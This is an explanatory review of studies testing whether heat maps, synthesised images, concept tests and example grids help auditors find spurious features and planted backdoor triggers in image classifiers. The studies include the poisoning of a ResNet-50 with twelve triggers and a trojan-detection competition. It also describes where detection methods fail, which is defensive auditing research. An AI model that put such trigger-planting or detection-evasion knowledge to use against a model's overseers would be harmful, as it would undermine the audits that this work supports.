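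One proposed method removes from a word's embedding whatever it shares with a list of related concepts. In a photograph of a horse, the map for "sheep" would then use only what distinguishes sheep from horses and other items on the list. With a list written by a language model, the average overlap rose to 51.6% for correct names but stayed almost the same, at 40.3%, for absent classes. On this measure, the method improved correct maps but did little to suppress misleading ones.

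A map that marks the horse for "sheep" may also be accurate, since the horse's legs and coat may have raised the model's "sheep" score. But the map isn't evidence that the model detected a sheep. Similarly, an ordinary classifier's map for "wolf" on a photograph of a husky can correctly mark whatever raised the "wolf" logit, even though the photograph contains no wolf. Changing the embedding produces a map that explains the score for an edited version of the word, not the score the model actually computed.

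### When a correct map looks wrong

People often judge a heat map by whether it marks what they would have looked at. Domeniconi and colleagues describe an imaginary X-ray classifier whose training images had a small cross at the bottom whenever there was a tumour. The classifier learns to detect the cross, so a correct map marks it. A doctor who expects to see the tumour marked may conclude that the map is bad, when the fault is in the classifier. Domeniconi and colleagues didn't test this argument on doctors.

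People can also trust a bad map because it matches their expectations. Adebayo and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias when an edge detector happens to highlight the parts of an image that seem relevant to its class. If people reject the map of the cross and accept the outline of the tumour, their ratings will favour methods that outline objects over methods that reveal shortcuts.

User studies can build in the same preference. Bilgiç and colleagues showed heat maps to 200 people and asked which class the model was focusing on, then counted an answer as correct if it matched the class name used to make the map. Their method improved people's accuracy, confidence and trust. This shows that it made the maps easier to match with class names, which helps someone looking for an object. But if a model's score for "wolf" came mostly from snow, a correct map would mark the snow, and few people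 would answer "wolf".

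## Finding a planted feature with heat maps and with synthesised images

An auditor uses an explanation to find faults, so a direct test is to plant a fault in a classifier and see whether the explanation helps anyone find it. Clark and colleagues tested five attribution methods this way, using a watermark. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted more kinds of feature and tested synthesised images as well as heat maps. Adebayo and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the spurious score, also tested what people notice without being told what to look for.

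### Twelve planted triggers

Casper and colleagues planted twelve wrong associations in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, each between a *trigger* and an unrelated class. They gave the wrong label to a small share of training images containing each trigger, then trained the network on the whole set twice more. Its accuracy on clean photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points. The success rate in the table is how often the network assigned new images with the trigger to the planted class.

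| Type | Trigger | Works on | Planted class | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley | Any image | Bullfrog | 95.8 |
| Patch | Clownfish | Any image | Albatross | 93.3 |
| Patch | Green star | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0 |
| Patch | Strawberry | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0 |
| Style | Jaguar | Any image | Vizsla | 98.1 |
| Style | Elephant skin | Any image | Ice cream | 100 |
| Style | Jellybeans | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0 |
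| Style | Wood grain | Ladles | Capuchin | 82.0 |
| Natural | Fork | Any image | Cicada | 30.8 |
| Natural | Apple | Any image | Bucket | 38.7 |
| Natural | Sandwich | Any image | Cellphone | 37.2 |
| Natural | Doughnut | Any image | Spoonbill | 42.8 |

A *patch* trigger is a 64-by-64-pixel picture pasted at a random position into one in every 3,000 training images. Casper and colleagues varied its colours and blurred its edges because the network might otherwise have learned to detect a sharp border instead of the picture. A *style* trigger changes the look of the whole photograph, for example by redrawing it with the texture of elephant skin.

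For the *natural* triggers, Casper and colleagues used an object detector to find training photographs that already contained, for example, a fork, and relabelled some of these as "cicada" without editing the images. They consider these triggers the most realistic, because any network trained on ImageNet learns similar associations, such as between forks and food. These triggers are also harder targets, because the network gives the planted answer less than half the time.

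Four of the triggers each work on only one class. For example, Casper and colleagues put a strawberry on images of red wolves and relabelled them "goose". For each of these images, they also put a strawberry on an image of another class and kept its correct label, so the network had to learn the combination of red wolf and strawberry.

### Heat maps of images that contain the trigger

Casper and colleagues tested the attribution methods only on patch triggers, which have a definite location. They planted the same patches in a second network, VGG-19, and ran 16 methods on 100 images with a patch. They scored each map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a reference map that was 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. They used an edge detector as the baseline.

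Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. LIME, the plain gradient, a sampling method for Shapley values and two other methods that alter parts of the image did modestly better than the edge detector on average. Casper and colleagues list no other method that did better, so methods such as Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and Kernel SHAP did not.

The methods did poorly even with the large advantage that every image contained the trigger. An auditor might not have any such images.

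However, the correlation depends on how well a map fills the square patch, which covers 8.2% of a 224 by 224 pixel image. Suppose the network recognises the smiley by its eyes and mouth, which make up a tenth of the patch. A map that marks exactly those pixels has a correlation of 0.30 with the reference map. A map that evenly marks a square twice as wide as the patch, and centred on it, gets 0.43, although three quarters of the marked pixels lie outside the patch.

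This may have favoured occlusion, which hides one square at a time and so produces broad, even patches of high scores. Casper and colleagues also warn that occlusion may not work as well for other faults, because it is known to struggle with features that are very small, very large or made up of several parts.

### Synthesised images without the trigger

The other half of the experiment used all twelve triggers and nine methods that synthesise images or search for them. These methods received the planted class but no images with the trigger. For the four triggers that work only on one class, they also received photographs of that class.

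| Method | How it produces an image | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Searches for a small pattern that changes the answer to the planted class | Among the worst |
| Feature visualisation with waves (two versions) | Adjusts waves to excite the class logit or neurons inside the network | Among the worst |
| Feature visualisation with a CPPN (two versions) | Adjusts a small network that draws the image | Class logit version among the best |
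| Adversarial patch | Optimises a patch pasted at random positions in many photographs | In between |
| RFLA-Perturb | Adjusts an image generator's internal values to draw such a patch | Among the best |
| RFLA-Gen | Retrains the generator, which can then draw many such patches | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | Looks for real pictures that affect the network as synthetic patches do | Among the best |

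RFLA stands for "robust feature-level adversaries". SNAFUE compares patches made by an image generator with a large collection of real pictures. It keeps the pictures that produce the most similar activations, then tests which work best when pasted into photographs. Its final images are therefore real pictures, which people can usually describe more easily than synthetic ones.

Casper and colleagues used each method to make 100 images per trigger and kept the ten that best met the method's objective. They asked 1,000 people to pick the trigger from eight options after seeing these images, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The participants were split into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw one method's images, and the tenth saw the images from all nine methods.

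No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time on average, and none worked on the style triggers. Showing all the images together gave the best overall result, but the advantage was not statistically significant.

In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report that people using the best method chose the correct trigger 49% of the time on average, but results varied widely between triggers. If people only guessed on the four style triggers, they must have been right about 67% of the time on the other eight triggers. An auditor would have a harder task, because these people chose from eight possible answers, while an auditor has to name the trigger from a strange picture without a list.

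Images for neurons inside the network helped less than images for the class logit. Casper and colleagues chose the ten inner neurons that raised the planted class's logit most when amplified. They think a network usually recognises a trigger from a pattern across many neurons, so one neuron's image may show only part of the trigger or something irrelevant.

### Why the two halves can't rank the methods

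Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis methods "do more with less" than attribution methods. Synthesis methods did work without images of the trigger, but the experiment doesn't show that they work better, because it scored the two kinds of method on measures that can't be converted into each other. It scored attribution methods by the correlation between a heat map and the square where the trigger was, and synthesis methods by the percentage of people who chose the right answer.

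The two measures could give different results for the same explanation. If a rough heat map were brightest on a smiley in the corner of a photograph, most people would probably name the smiley, because it is already visible in the photograph, but the correlation might still be low. A fair comparison would ask the same multiple-choice question of people who had seen the heat maps, and would include the natural triggers.

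### Guessing four secret triggers

The network also contained four natural triggers that Casper and colleagues had kept secret. In the 2024 competition, five teams tried to guess them using any method. The table lists the teams' answers, with the planted class in brackets after each trigger.

| Entry | Spoon (lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (coho salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
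| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

The competition counted some answers as mistakes because nobody had planted the features they named, but the network may well rely on those features anyway. Boxing gloves often appear with punching bags, for example, and a barrel looks like a drum.

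Activation maximisation tends to produce an image of whatever excites a class most. For "punching bag", that is usually the object and its normal surroundings. In tests of Prototype Generation, a form of feature visualisation, maximising the logit hid planted triggers behind these stronger features, and the problem was still visible after the objective was changed. FEUD and RFLA-Gen2 therefore penalise images that resemble the planted class. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), FEUD then tries to make the recovered trigger easier to recognise by describing it in words and redrawing it with a diffusion model.

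The two entries that found all four triggers also had the advantage of comparing the network with a clean one. TextCAVs is a version of concept activation that needs only a word for each concept, not example images. It uses CLIP to turn the word into a direction in the network's activations, then measures how sensitive a class is to that direction. Its designer used a language model to generate the words, then ranked them by how much more sensitive the altered network was to them than an ordinary ImageNet network. An auditor could use this approach only if they had a similar network known to be free of the fault.

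RFLA-Gen2 also achieved the highest score yet in the multiple-choice test. Casper, Yun and colleagues conclude that people can now find every patch and natural trigger with at least one method, but still can't find style triggers. All of these results come from convolutional networks, so they don't show whether the methods would find triggers in a vision transformer.

### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues used spurious features closer to those an auditor might meet. They trained classifiers to estimate a child's age group from a hand X-ray, grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, and distinguish ten dog breeds. In each case, they gave the images in one class a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They then used the spurious score to select spurious and normal models, and compared their explanations.

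Adebayo and colleagues tested four attribution methods with three measures, all of which use the structural similarity index (SSIM), a score of how alike two pictures look. They treat an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

- *Known-signal detection* compares a spurious model's map of an image with the feature to an ideal map that marks only the feature. A high value is good.
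- *Cause for concern* compares the maps of a spurious and a normal model on images without the feature. A high value means that someone who has only such images is unlikely to notice anything wrong.
- *False alarm* compares the two models' maps on images with the feature. A high value means that a normal model can look like a spurious one.

The table gives the values for hand X-rays. The first number in each cell is for the tag and the second is for the blur.

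| Method | Known-signal detection | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65, 0.21 | 0.37, 0.28 | 0.51, 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.20 | 0.39, 0.29 | 0.55, 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67, 0.19 | 0.35, 0.24 | 0.53, 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81, 0.13 | 0.75, 0.64 | 0.68, 0.51 |

When the image contained the tag, the maps of spurious models marked it fairly well. The results for stripes were similar, but all four methods failed on the blur. Guided backpropagation was the best at marking the tag, but it was also the most likely to make a normal model look faulty.

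Adebayo and colleagues also measured how closely a normal model's map resembled the ideal map for a spurious model, where a high score means a false alarm. On dog breeds, the plain gradient scored 0.76 for normal models and 0.71 for spurious ones. By this measure, its maps pointed to the tag slightly more when the model did not rely on it. This agrees with Clark and colleagues' finding that a watermark stands out whatever the network has learned.

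The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. A similarity of 0.37 is weak, so the plain gradient's maps did differ between the spurious and normal models, even on images without the tag. But two normal models can also produce different maps, and an auditor cannot tell from such a difference that a hospital tag is responsible.

### Concepts and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues tested concept activation using the planted features and six regions of the hand that a radiologist would inspect. When they tested for the planted features directly, the method detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but struggled with the blur. When they tested only the six regions, the scores of spurious and normal models were too similar to tell apart. Concept activation raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps.

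Training-example ranking gave a similar result. For an X-ray with a tag, a spurious model's most influential training images more often had tags too, so someone who chose such an X-ray and looked for tags could find the fault. But someone who checked only whether the influential images came from the correct class would have been more confident in the spurious model, because the planted feature improved this measure.

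### A study with and without a warning

To test whether people could use these explanations, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated whether they would recommend each dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One group knew about the possible spurious features in advance and the other did not. The table gives the median ratings. The last row is for participants who saw only the model's predictions.

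| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-example ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked without a warning, and that with a warning, only concept activation led people to reject spurious models, and only when the spurious feature was visible. Whether the methods worked without a warning depends on what counts as working. All three kinds of explanation then lowered the median rating for spurious models from 4 to 3, and the differences from the group without explanations were statistically significant. SmoothGrad and concept activation did this while leaving the median for normal models at 4. People apparently became more doubtful, but 3 is the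 middle of the scale, and in practice they might still have approved the model.

Even the successful case is less useful than it seems, because someone who already suspects a hospital tag can compute the spurious score without any explanation method.

### Whether the information is there but invisible

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue that the three measures of Adebayo and colleagues are hard to interpret. To show this, they drew artificial heat maps for a simple task with a planted stripe. "Ideal" maps marked the stripe, or the place where it would have been, whenever a perfect method should do so, while "random" maps contained only noise. The two kinds scored almost the same on cause for concern (0.991 for ideal maps and 0.996 for random ones) and on known-signal detection (1.000 and 0.965).

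They propose replacing the person with a second classifier, the *detector*, which takes an explanation as input and predicts whether it came from a spurious model. The score is the detector's accuracy on models not used to train it, so 0.5 means the explanations contain nothing it could use. Because the score doesn't depend on the form of the explanation, it can be used to compare heat maps with concepts or training examples. The score was 0.82 for the ideal artificial maps and 0.51 for the random ones.

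For each planted feature, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 spurious models and 100 normal ones. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 models in each group and tested it on explanations from the other 30. The images were simple computer-drawn shapes from two collections, *dSprites* and *3dshapes*. The table gives the accuracy for Integrated Gradients, first over all images and then over the hardest ones, which neither contained the planted feature nor belonged to the class associated with it.

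| Planted feature | dSprites: all | dSprites: hardest | 3dshapes: all | 3dshapes: hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

On 3dshapes, the detector was almost always right even when the image showed no sign of the planted feature. Ranking training examples also worked well, and beat the heat maps on dSprites. The third kind of explanation, which extracts concepts from the network's activations, was generally the weakest.

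The paper's title says that some explanations "may be effective" for unknown spurious features, but an auditor who didn't already know the feature could not have trained the paper's detector. It was trained on labelled explanations from 140 models, half of which relied on the feature it had to detect. The detector may also have responded to some other side effect of training on altered images, which would show that a model was unusual but not what it relied on.

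Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that people often can't see the information the detector uses, so the two papers are compatible. One found that people and simple comparisons of maps miss the fault, and the other found that a program trained for the purpose can detect traces of it. For an auditor, the reply is mainly a reason to develop better tools for reading heat maps.

### Comparing a suspect network with normal ones

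A more realistic comparison doesn't require examples of the fault. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) assumes that the auditor has a set of normal networks and wants to know whether another network behaves differently. It tests explanation methods on networks with known anomalies, such as a planted trigger. A method succeeds if its explanations for the anomalous network are clearly different from those for the normal networks, allowing for how much the normal networks' explanations differ from one another.

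The methods could detect large differences, such as those caused by training a network to rely on shape or to resist adversarial examples. They had difficulty with subtler ones, such as those caused by incomplete training data. Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the explanations could pick out the images that cause the unusual behaviour, such as those containing a planted trigger. Heat maps and *caricatures*, a kind of feature visualisation that exaggerates what a network detects in a photograph, generally failed at this. An auditor who knows that a network is unusual therefore still has to find out which feature is responsible.

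### Known and unknown features

An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on a hospital tag needs one comparison, with and without the tag, to check. Finding an unsuspected feature is a different task, because the auditor has to come across it, notice it and then recognise that it matters.

Heat maps can fail at each of these steps. Adebayo and colleagues point out that the image has to contain the feature and that the map has to explain the class associated with it. Rare features are therefore easy to miss. Casper and colleagues put each patch trigger into one in 3,000 training images. An auditor who inspected the maps of 200 images drawn at random from that training set would have about a 6% chance of seeing a given patch. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need to inspect the maps of about 9,000 images.

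To spot a planted feature from a heat map, a viewer also has to find the feature suspicious. A map that highlights a tag is easy to question, but if the planted feature is a blurred background in an X-ray, the map may look normal.

With concept activation, the auditor has to think of a concept before testing it. ACE finds concepts automatically by dividing images into segments and treating recurring segments as concepts. Adebayo and colleagues found that its segmentation separated the tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of the examples they checked, and that it was ineffective for stripes and blur. The auditor can also lengthen the list of concepts, as TextCAVs does with a language model, but this works only for features that a person or program would name.

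The main advantage of synthesis methods for this task is that they work without an image containing the feature or a name for it. But they need a class to start from. Casper and colleagues supplied the planted class, while an auditor of an ImageNet classifier would have to examine 1,000 classes and decide which features in the synthesised images didn't belong.

SNAFUE has found faults that nobody planted. Casper and colleagues applied it to pairs of similar classes in an ordinary ResNet-18. Pasting a picture of a cat onto an envelope could make the network classify the envelope as a "carton". Pictures of young children could make it classify a tandem bicycle as a "tricycle", presumably because children often appear with tricycles in the training photographs. SNAFUE had tested each picture by pasting it into photographs, so its effect on the classification was clear. But it was unclear which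 property of the picture mattered, since a patch that shows a cat also contains fur, a colour and a background.

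## Whether explanations beat looking at examples

An auditor can learn something about a classifier without any explanation method, by running test photographs through it and comparing those it scores highly with those it doesn't. Sixt and colleagues recall that ordinary Twitter users discovered from outputs alone that the site's image-cropping program favoured white people over people of colour. An explanation method is only worth using if the auditor can learn more from it than from comparing outputs.

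When the experiments with planted triggers came out in 2023, Casper, their first author, argued that heat maps fail this test. A heat map only shows which parts of one input influenced one output, so it is little help in predicting how the model will treat images unlike those the auditor already has. For images the auditor already has, he thought looking for features that go with particular answers would work just as well. He did not extend the criticism to methods that synthesise images. He also said he knew of no paper that had compared heat maps with examining examples.

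### What a sorted set of photographs can reveal

Whether Casper's argument holds depends on the photographs. The table gives the two toy classifiers' "wolf" logits for four photographs. The classifiers are f = a + 4·min(s, 0.5) − 1.5 and h = 2.8a + 0.4·min(s, 0.5) − 1.5, where a is the animal evidence and s is the amount of snow.

| Photograph | a | s | f | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.22 |
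| Husky in snow | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.74 |
| Wolf on grass | 0.9 | 0 | −0.6 | 1.02 |
| Husky on grass | 0.2 | 0 | −1.3 | −0.94 |

Sorting the photographs by f puts the two snowy ones on top, while sorting by h puts the two wolves on top. The auditor can tell the classifiers apart this way, but could not with feature visualisation, which produced the same image for both.

But if every wolf in the folder stands in snow and every husky on grass, only the first and last rows remain. Both classifiers rank them the same way, so the auditor can't tell whether the animal or the snow matters. LIME would show the difference because it hides each feature separately. For the wolf in snow, it would give the animal a weight of 0.9 and the snow 2.0 for f, but the animal 2.52 and the snow 0.2 for h. Examples are therefore least informative when a spurious feature almost always accompanies its class, which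 is also when ordinary accuracy tests miss the fault.

### Heat maps and nearest neighbours

Casper was mistaken about the literature. Two years earlier, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, had compared heat maps with similar training images. They showed 320 lay people photographs with the label chosen by a ResNet-34 and its confidence in that label. The participants had to decide whether the label was correct. One group saw nothing else, and each of the others also saw one of these:

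- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from *Extremal Perturbation*, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the class its highest score
- a map from a *salient-object detector*, a separate program that marks the most conspicuous object without using the classifier
- the three *nearest neighbours*, which are the training photographs of the predicted class that produce the most similar activations in the network.

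They also tried the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP in a pilot study, but dropped them because the maps were too noisy to help. The table gives the average accuracy on ImageNet and on a harder set of 120 dog breeds.

| Help | ImageNet (%) | Dog breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Salient-object detector | 72.06 | 61.67 |
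| Nearest neighbours | 76.08 | 57.20 |

On ImageNet, nearest neighbours did significantly better than Grad-CAM and the salient-object detector. Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, the two heat maps that explain the classifier, were not significantly better than the detector, which doesn't use the classifier at all. On dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate with Extremal Perturbation or nearest neighbours than when they saw only the classifier's confidence. The neighbours often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the true one, which made a wrong label seem right.

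These accuracies are low. Two thirds of the test images had wrong labels, half of them because the images were adversarial examples. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%, which is higher than any group scored on dog breeds.

The results were better when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial examples and weighted the rest by how often such photographs occur. On ImageNet, a program that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.79% of the time. People who saw only the confidence were right 84.79% of the time, and those who also saw a heat map reached up to 88.77%. On dog breeds, the program was right 81.14% of the time. People who saw only the confidence did worse than the program, as did people who saw any of the heat maps. Only people who saw nearest neighbours did better, at 82.88%. Heat maps can help people judge labels for everyday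 objects, but there is no sign that they help more than examples do.

Before each question, however, every participant saw three random training photographs of the predicted class. The study therefore compared what a heat map adds to these examples with what better-chosen examples add.

Judging labels is also a different task from finding out what a classifier relies on. Seeing other lorikeets helps a participant decide whether a bird is a lorikeet, whatever the classifier relies on. If a classifier labels a wolf correctly because of the snow, the right answer in this study is still "yes", so noticing the snow doesn't help the participant. Nguyen and colleagues had made the comparison that Casper thought was missing, but not for the task he had in mind.

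### A grid of images sorted by logit

Sixt and colleagues did test that task, asking people which features a classifier relied on and using a plain grid of images as the control. The images showed two computer-generated animals made of blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy. Peeky has one pair of legs pulled in towards the middle of its body, while Stretchy's legs extend outwards.

For a narrow range of leg positions, the animal was equally likely to be a Stretchy or a Peeky, so other features could help the classifier. In this range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. The shape of the blocks was also correlated with the class, but only where leg position already determined the class. Background colour and posture were random.

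A program drew the animals, so Sixt and colleagues could change one attribute at a time and measure the effect on the classifier. In the table, R² is the share of variation in the logit's change that a straight-line relationship with the attribute explains.

| Attribute | Answers changed (%) | Median change in logit | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.68 | 2.493 | 0.933 |
| Animal colour | 7.08 | 0.886 | 0.751 |
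| Block shape | 3.92 | 0.577 | 0.307 |
| Background colour | 2.64 | 0.523 | 0.006 |
| Bending (part of posture) | 3.64 | 0.605 | 0.000 |

They counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant.

The study had 240 participants, divided equally among three kinds of explanation. Everyone saw 50 images.

- The *grid* had five columns, running from images the classifier was very certain were Peekies to those it was very certain were Stretchies.
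- The *counterfactuals* came from the invertible network, with each row showing one animal as its logit moved from one class towards the other.
- The *concepts* were patterns that a program had found in the network's activations, each illustrated by five images with the matching regions highlighted.

Participants watched three tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. They then marked each attribute as relevant or irrelevant and gave a written reason. Sixt and colleagues excluded 48 people whose reasons were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding, leaving 192. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%.

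| Explanation | Overall | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Concepts | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

Counterfactuals and the grid did not differ significantly overall. Counterfactuals were significantly better for legs and colour and significantly worse for background, but Sixt and colleagues had not planned these comparisons before collecting the data.

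Colour was hard to spot in the grid because it correlated only weakly with the class. Many participants expected a relevant feature to hold for every image, so they dismissed colour as soon as they saw a blue Stretchy. In a row of counterfactuals, the same animal visibly changed colour as its logit changed.

The background also changed very slightly. Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to measure the attributes and found that the background changed by an average of 0.045 along a row, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour. Of the participants who mentioned noticing the background change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant and 9 thought the change was too slight to matter.

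These 12 people were partly right. By the causal definition of reliance, the classifier does rely on the background a little, since changing the background altered 2.64% of the classifier's answers. Changing the shape, which the study counted as relevant, altered only 3.92%, and bending the animal changed the logit by more than changing the shape did. Shape differed in that its effect had a more consistent direction. So part of the drop from 95.8% to 79.0% comes from how the study defined a correct answer.

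Participants who used the concepts did much worse than guessing, so the concepts must have misled them. They expected the program to highlight only a relevant feature, but it often highlighted the whole animal, which fits colour, shape and posture equally well. Heat maps have the same weakness when several features occupy the same pixels. Sixt and colleagues designed the images so that features would overlap in this way but did not test heat maps on them, so the result is only a reason to expect heat maps to do badly.

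Both successful methods had favourable conditions. The grid only had to reveal a handful of attributes, and these varied enough for 50 images to separate them. Ordinary photographs can differ in hundreds of ways, some of which rarely vary independently. The counterfactuals came from a network with an exact inverse. A separate image generator would probably introduce more irrelevant changes, and even a tiny one misled people in this study.

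### Synthesised images and real photographs

The easiest alternative to feature visualisation is to show the photographs that excite a unit most. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) included such photographs only as a baseline, but they helped participants more than the synthesised images did. Each participant saw nine images that strongly excited one feature map of Inception-V1 and nine that excited it very little. The images were either synthesised with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues or taken from ImageNet. The participant then chose which of two new photographs excited the feature map more.

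People chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised images, 92% with photographs and close to 50% with no reference images. With photographs, they were also more confident and took about 3.7 seconds less per correct answer. When they saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to about 65% for a synthesised image and 73% for a photograph. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. Using feature maps that Olah and colleagues had picked out as easy to interpret didn't help significantly either.

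The main experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 gave similar results. Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as possible by choosing two new photographs, one that activated the feature map very strongly and one that hardly activated it. They therefore regard their figures as an upper limit on how much the images help.

One objection to this comparison is that participants could match photographs by general appearance without knowing what the feature map responds to. If it responds to dogs' eyes, the nine photographs will show dogs' faces, and a participant who picks the new photograph with a dog in it will usually be right. Defenders of feature visualisation claim that a synthesised image can isolate the eye, which is the actual cause of the response.

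In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim with an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly excited a feature map and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants saw nine reference images and had to choose the copy that excited the feature map more. If synthesised images isolate the cause of the activation, they should help participants more than photographs do.

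| Reference images | Two different photographs: correct (%) | Two covered copies: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesised | 82 | 67 |
| Photographs | 92 | 67 |
| Some of each | Not tested | 67 |
| Photographs blurred except for one patch | Not tested | 66 |
| None | About 50 | 60 |

Explanations did not beat examples, and every kind of reference image helped by about the same small amount. A simple rule that ignores the network, choosing the copy in which the square hides less of the main object, was right 63% of the time. People shown the best explanations did only about four percentage points better than that. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the people recruited online, which suggests that carelessness was not the problem.

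Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the covering squares were a coarse test. A square 90 pixels wide will often hide the whole face along with the eye, so the experiment may not detect the precision that synthesised images are supposed to offer. Both studies also used the 2017 method, so they don't show how images from newer methods such as MACO would compare with photographs.

Photographs can't reveal a planted trigger that none of them contains, whereas a synthesised image might. Neither experiment could have shown this limit, because participants only had to predict responses to ordinary photographs, which contain the features that matter for that task.

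### Accurate maps and useful maps

Researchers usually use automatic scores to compare heat maps, and assume that a map with better scores will be more useful. Nguyen and colleagues checked this for three scores that measure how well a map marks the object. The strongest correlation with people's accuracy was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and the others were mostly close to zero. People often judged the label correctly even when the map missed the object.

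In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025), 166 graduates in information or communication technology each worked with Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they saw three photographs with heat maps. They then estimated what percentage of the class's images a ResNet-50 would label correctly, and predicted whether it would be right about each of six further photographs. The last column of the table shows the number of automatic scores, out of seven, on which each method came first.

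| Method | Average error of the estimate (percentage points) | Wrong predictions (%) | Scores on which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 | 37 | 2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 | 39 | 4 |
| LIME | 21.3 | 40 | 1 |

Guided backpropagation had the best automatic scores overall, but Grad-CAM helped people most. People's estimates were significantly better with Grad-CAM than with either of the other methods, though their predictions for single photographs were significantly better only than with LIME. Guided backpropagation also did badly in the original randomisation tests, so good automatic scores don't guarantee success in those tests either.

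The differences are small, however, and Kares and colleagues gave all three groups heat maps. No group saw only the photographs, so the study can't show whether any of the maps was better than no map.

Another drawback of comparing existing methods is that their maps differ in appearance as well as accuracy. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this by making artificial heat maps and controlling how accurate they were. They used wavy curves instead of images so that people couldn't rely on recognising objects. A simulated classifier assigned each curve to one of two classes based on whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the curve had similar peaks and valleys that did not affect the class.

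The heat map either marked exactly the stretch of the curve that mattered or was shifted to one side, covering only 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch. Each of the 200 participants saw heat maps at only one of these four levels of accuracy. After 20 practice curves with feedback, they predicted the classifier's answers for 20 more curves without feedback.

| Stretch covered by the map (%) | Correct predictions (%) | Agreed that they understood the classifier (%) |
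|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.0 | 59 |
| 85 | 62.5 | Not given |
| 70 | 54.4 | 40 |
| 55 | 52.5 | 37 |

The maps' accuracy clearly mattered. With maps that covered 70% or less, people did little better than guessing, and nobody got more than 75% right. The difference in results between 85% and 100% maps was too uncertain to interpret, so two heat-map methods whose accuracy differs by that much might be equally useful or noticeably different in usefulness.

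Even perfect maps didn't help everyone. Of the 51 people given them, 23 predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, and many of the others stayed near 50%. Only 12 of those 23 could correctly describe what the classifier was looking for. A perfect map showed where to look, but people had to work out for themselves that the difference was between a peak and a valley.

As in the study by Kares and colleagues, everyone had some kind of map, so the poor results at 70% and 55% could mean either that inaccurate maps are useless or that they are worse than nothing because they draw attention to the wrong place. It is also uncertain how far results from artificial curves apply to photographs. People looking at a photograph can often see that a map has missed the object, although this won't help them if the classifier relies on something other than the object.

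### What people prefer

Examples are popular as well as easy to produce. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues showed people two explanations of the same prediction and asked which was better. For images, the options were LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM), saliency maps, Anchor and the most similar training images. People chose the training images in 89.6% of the comparisons that included them.

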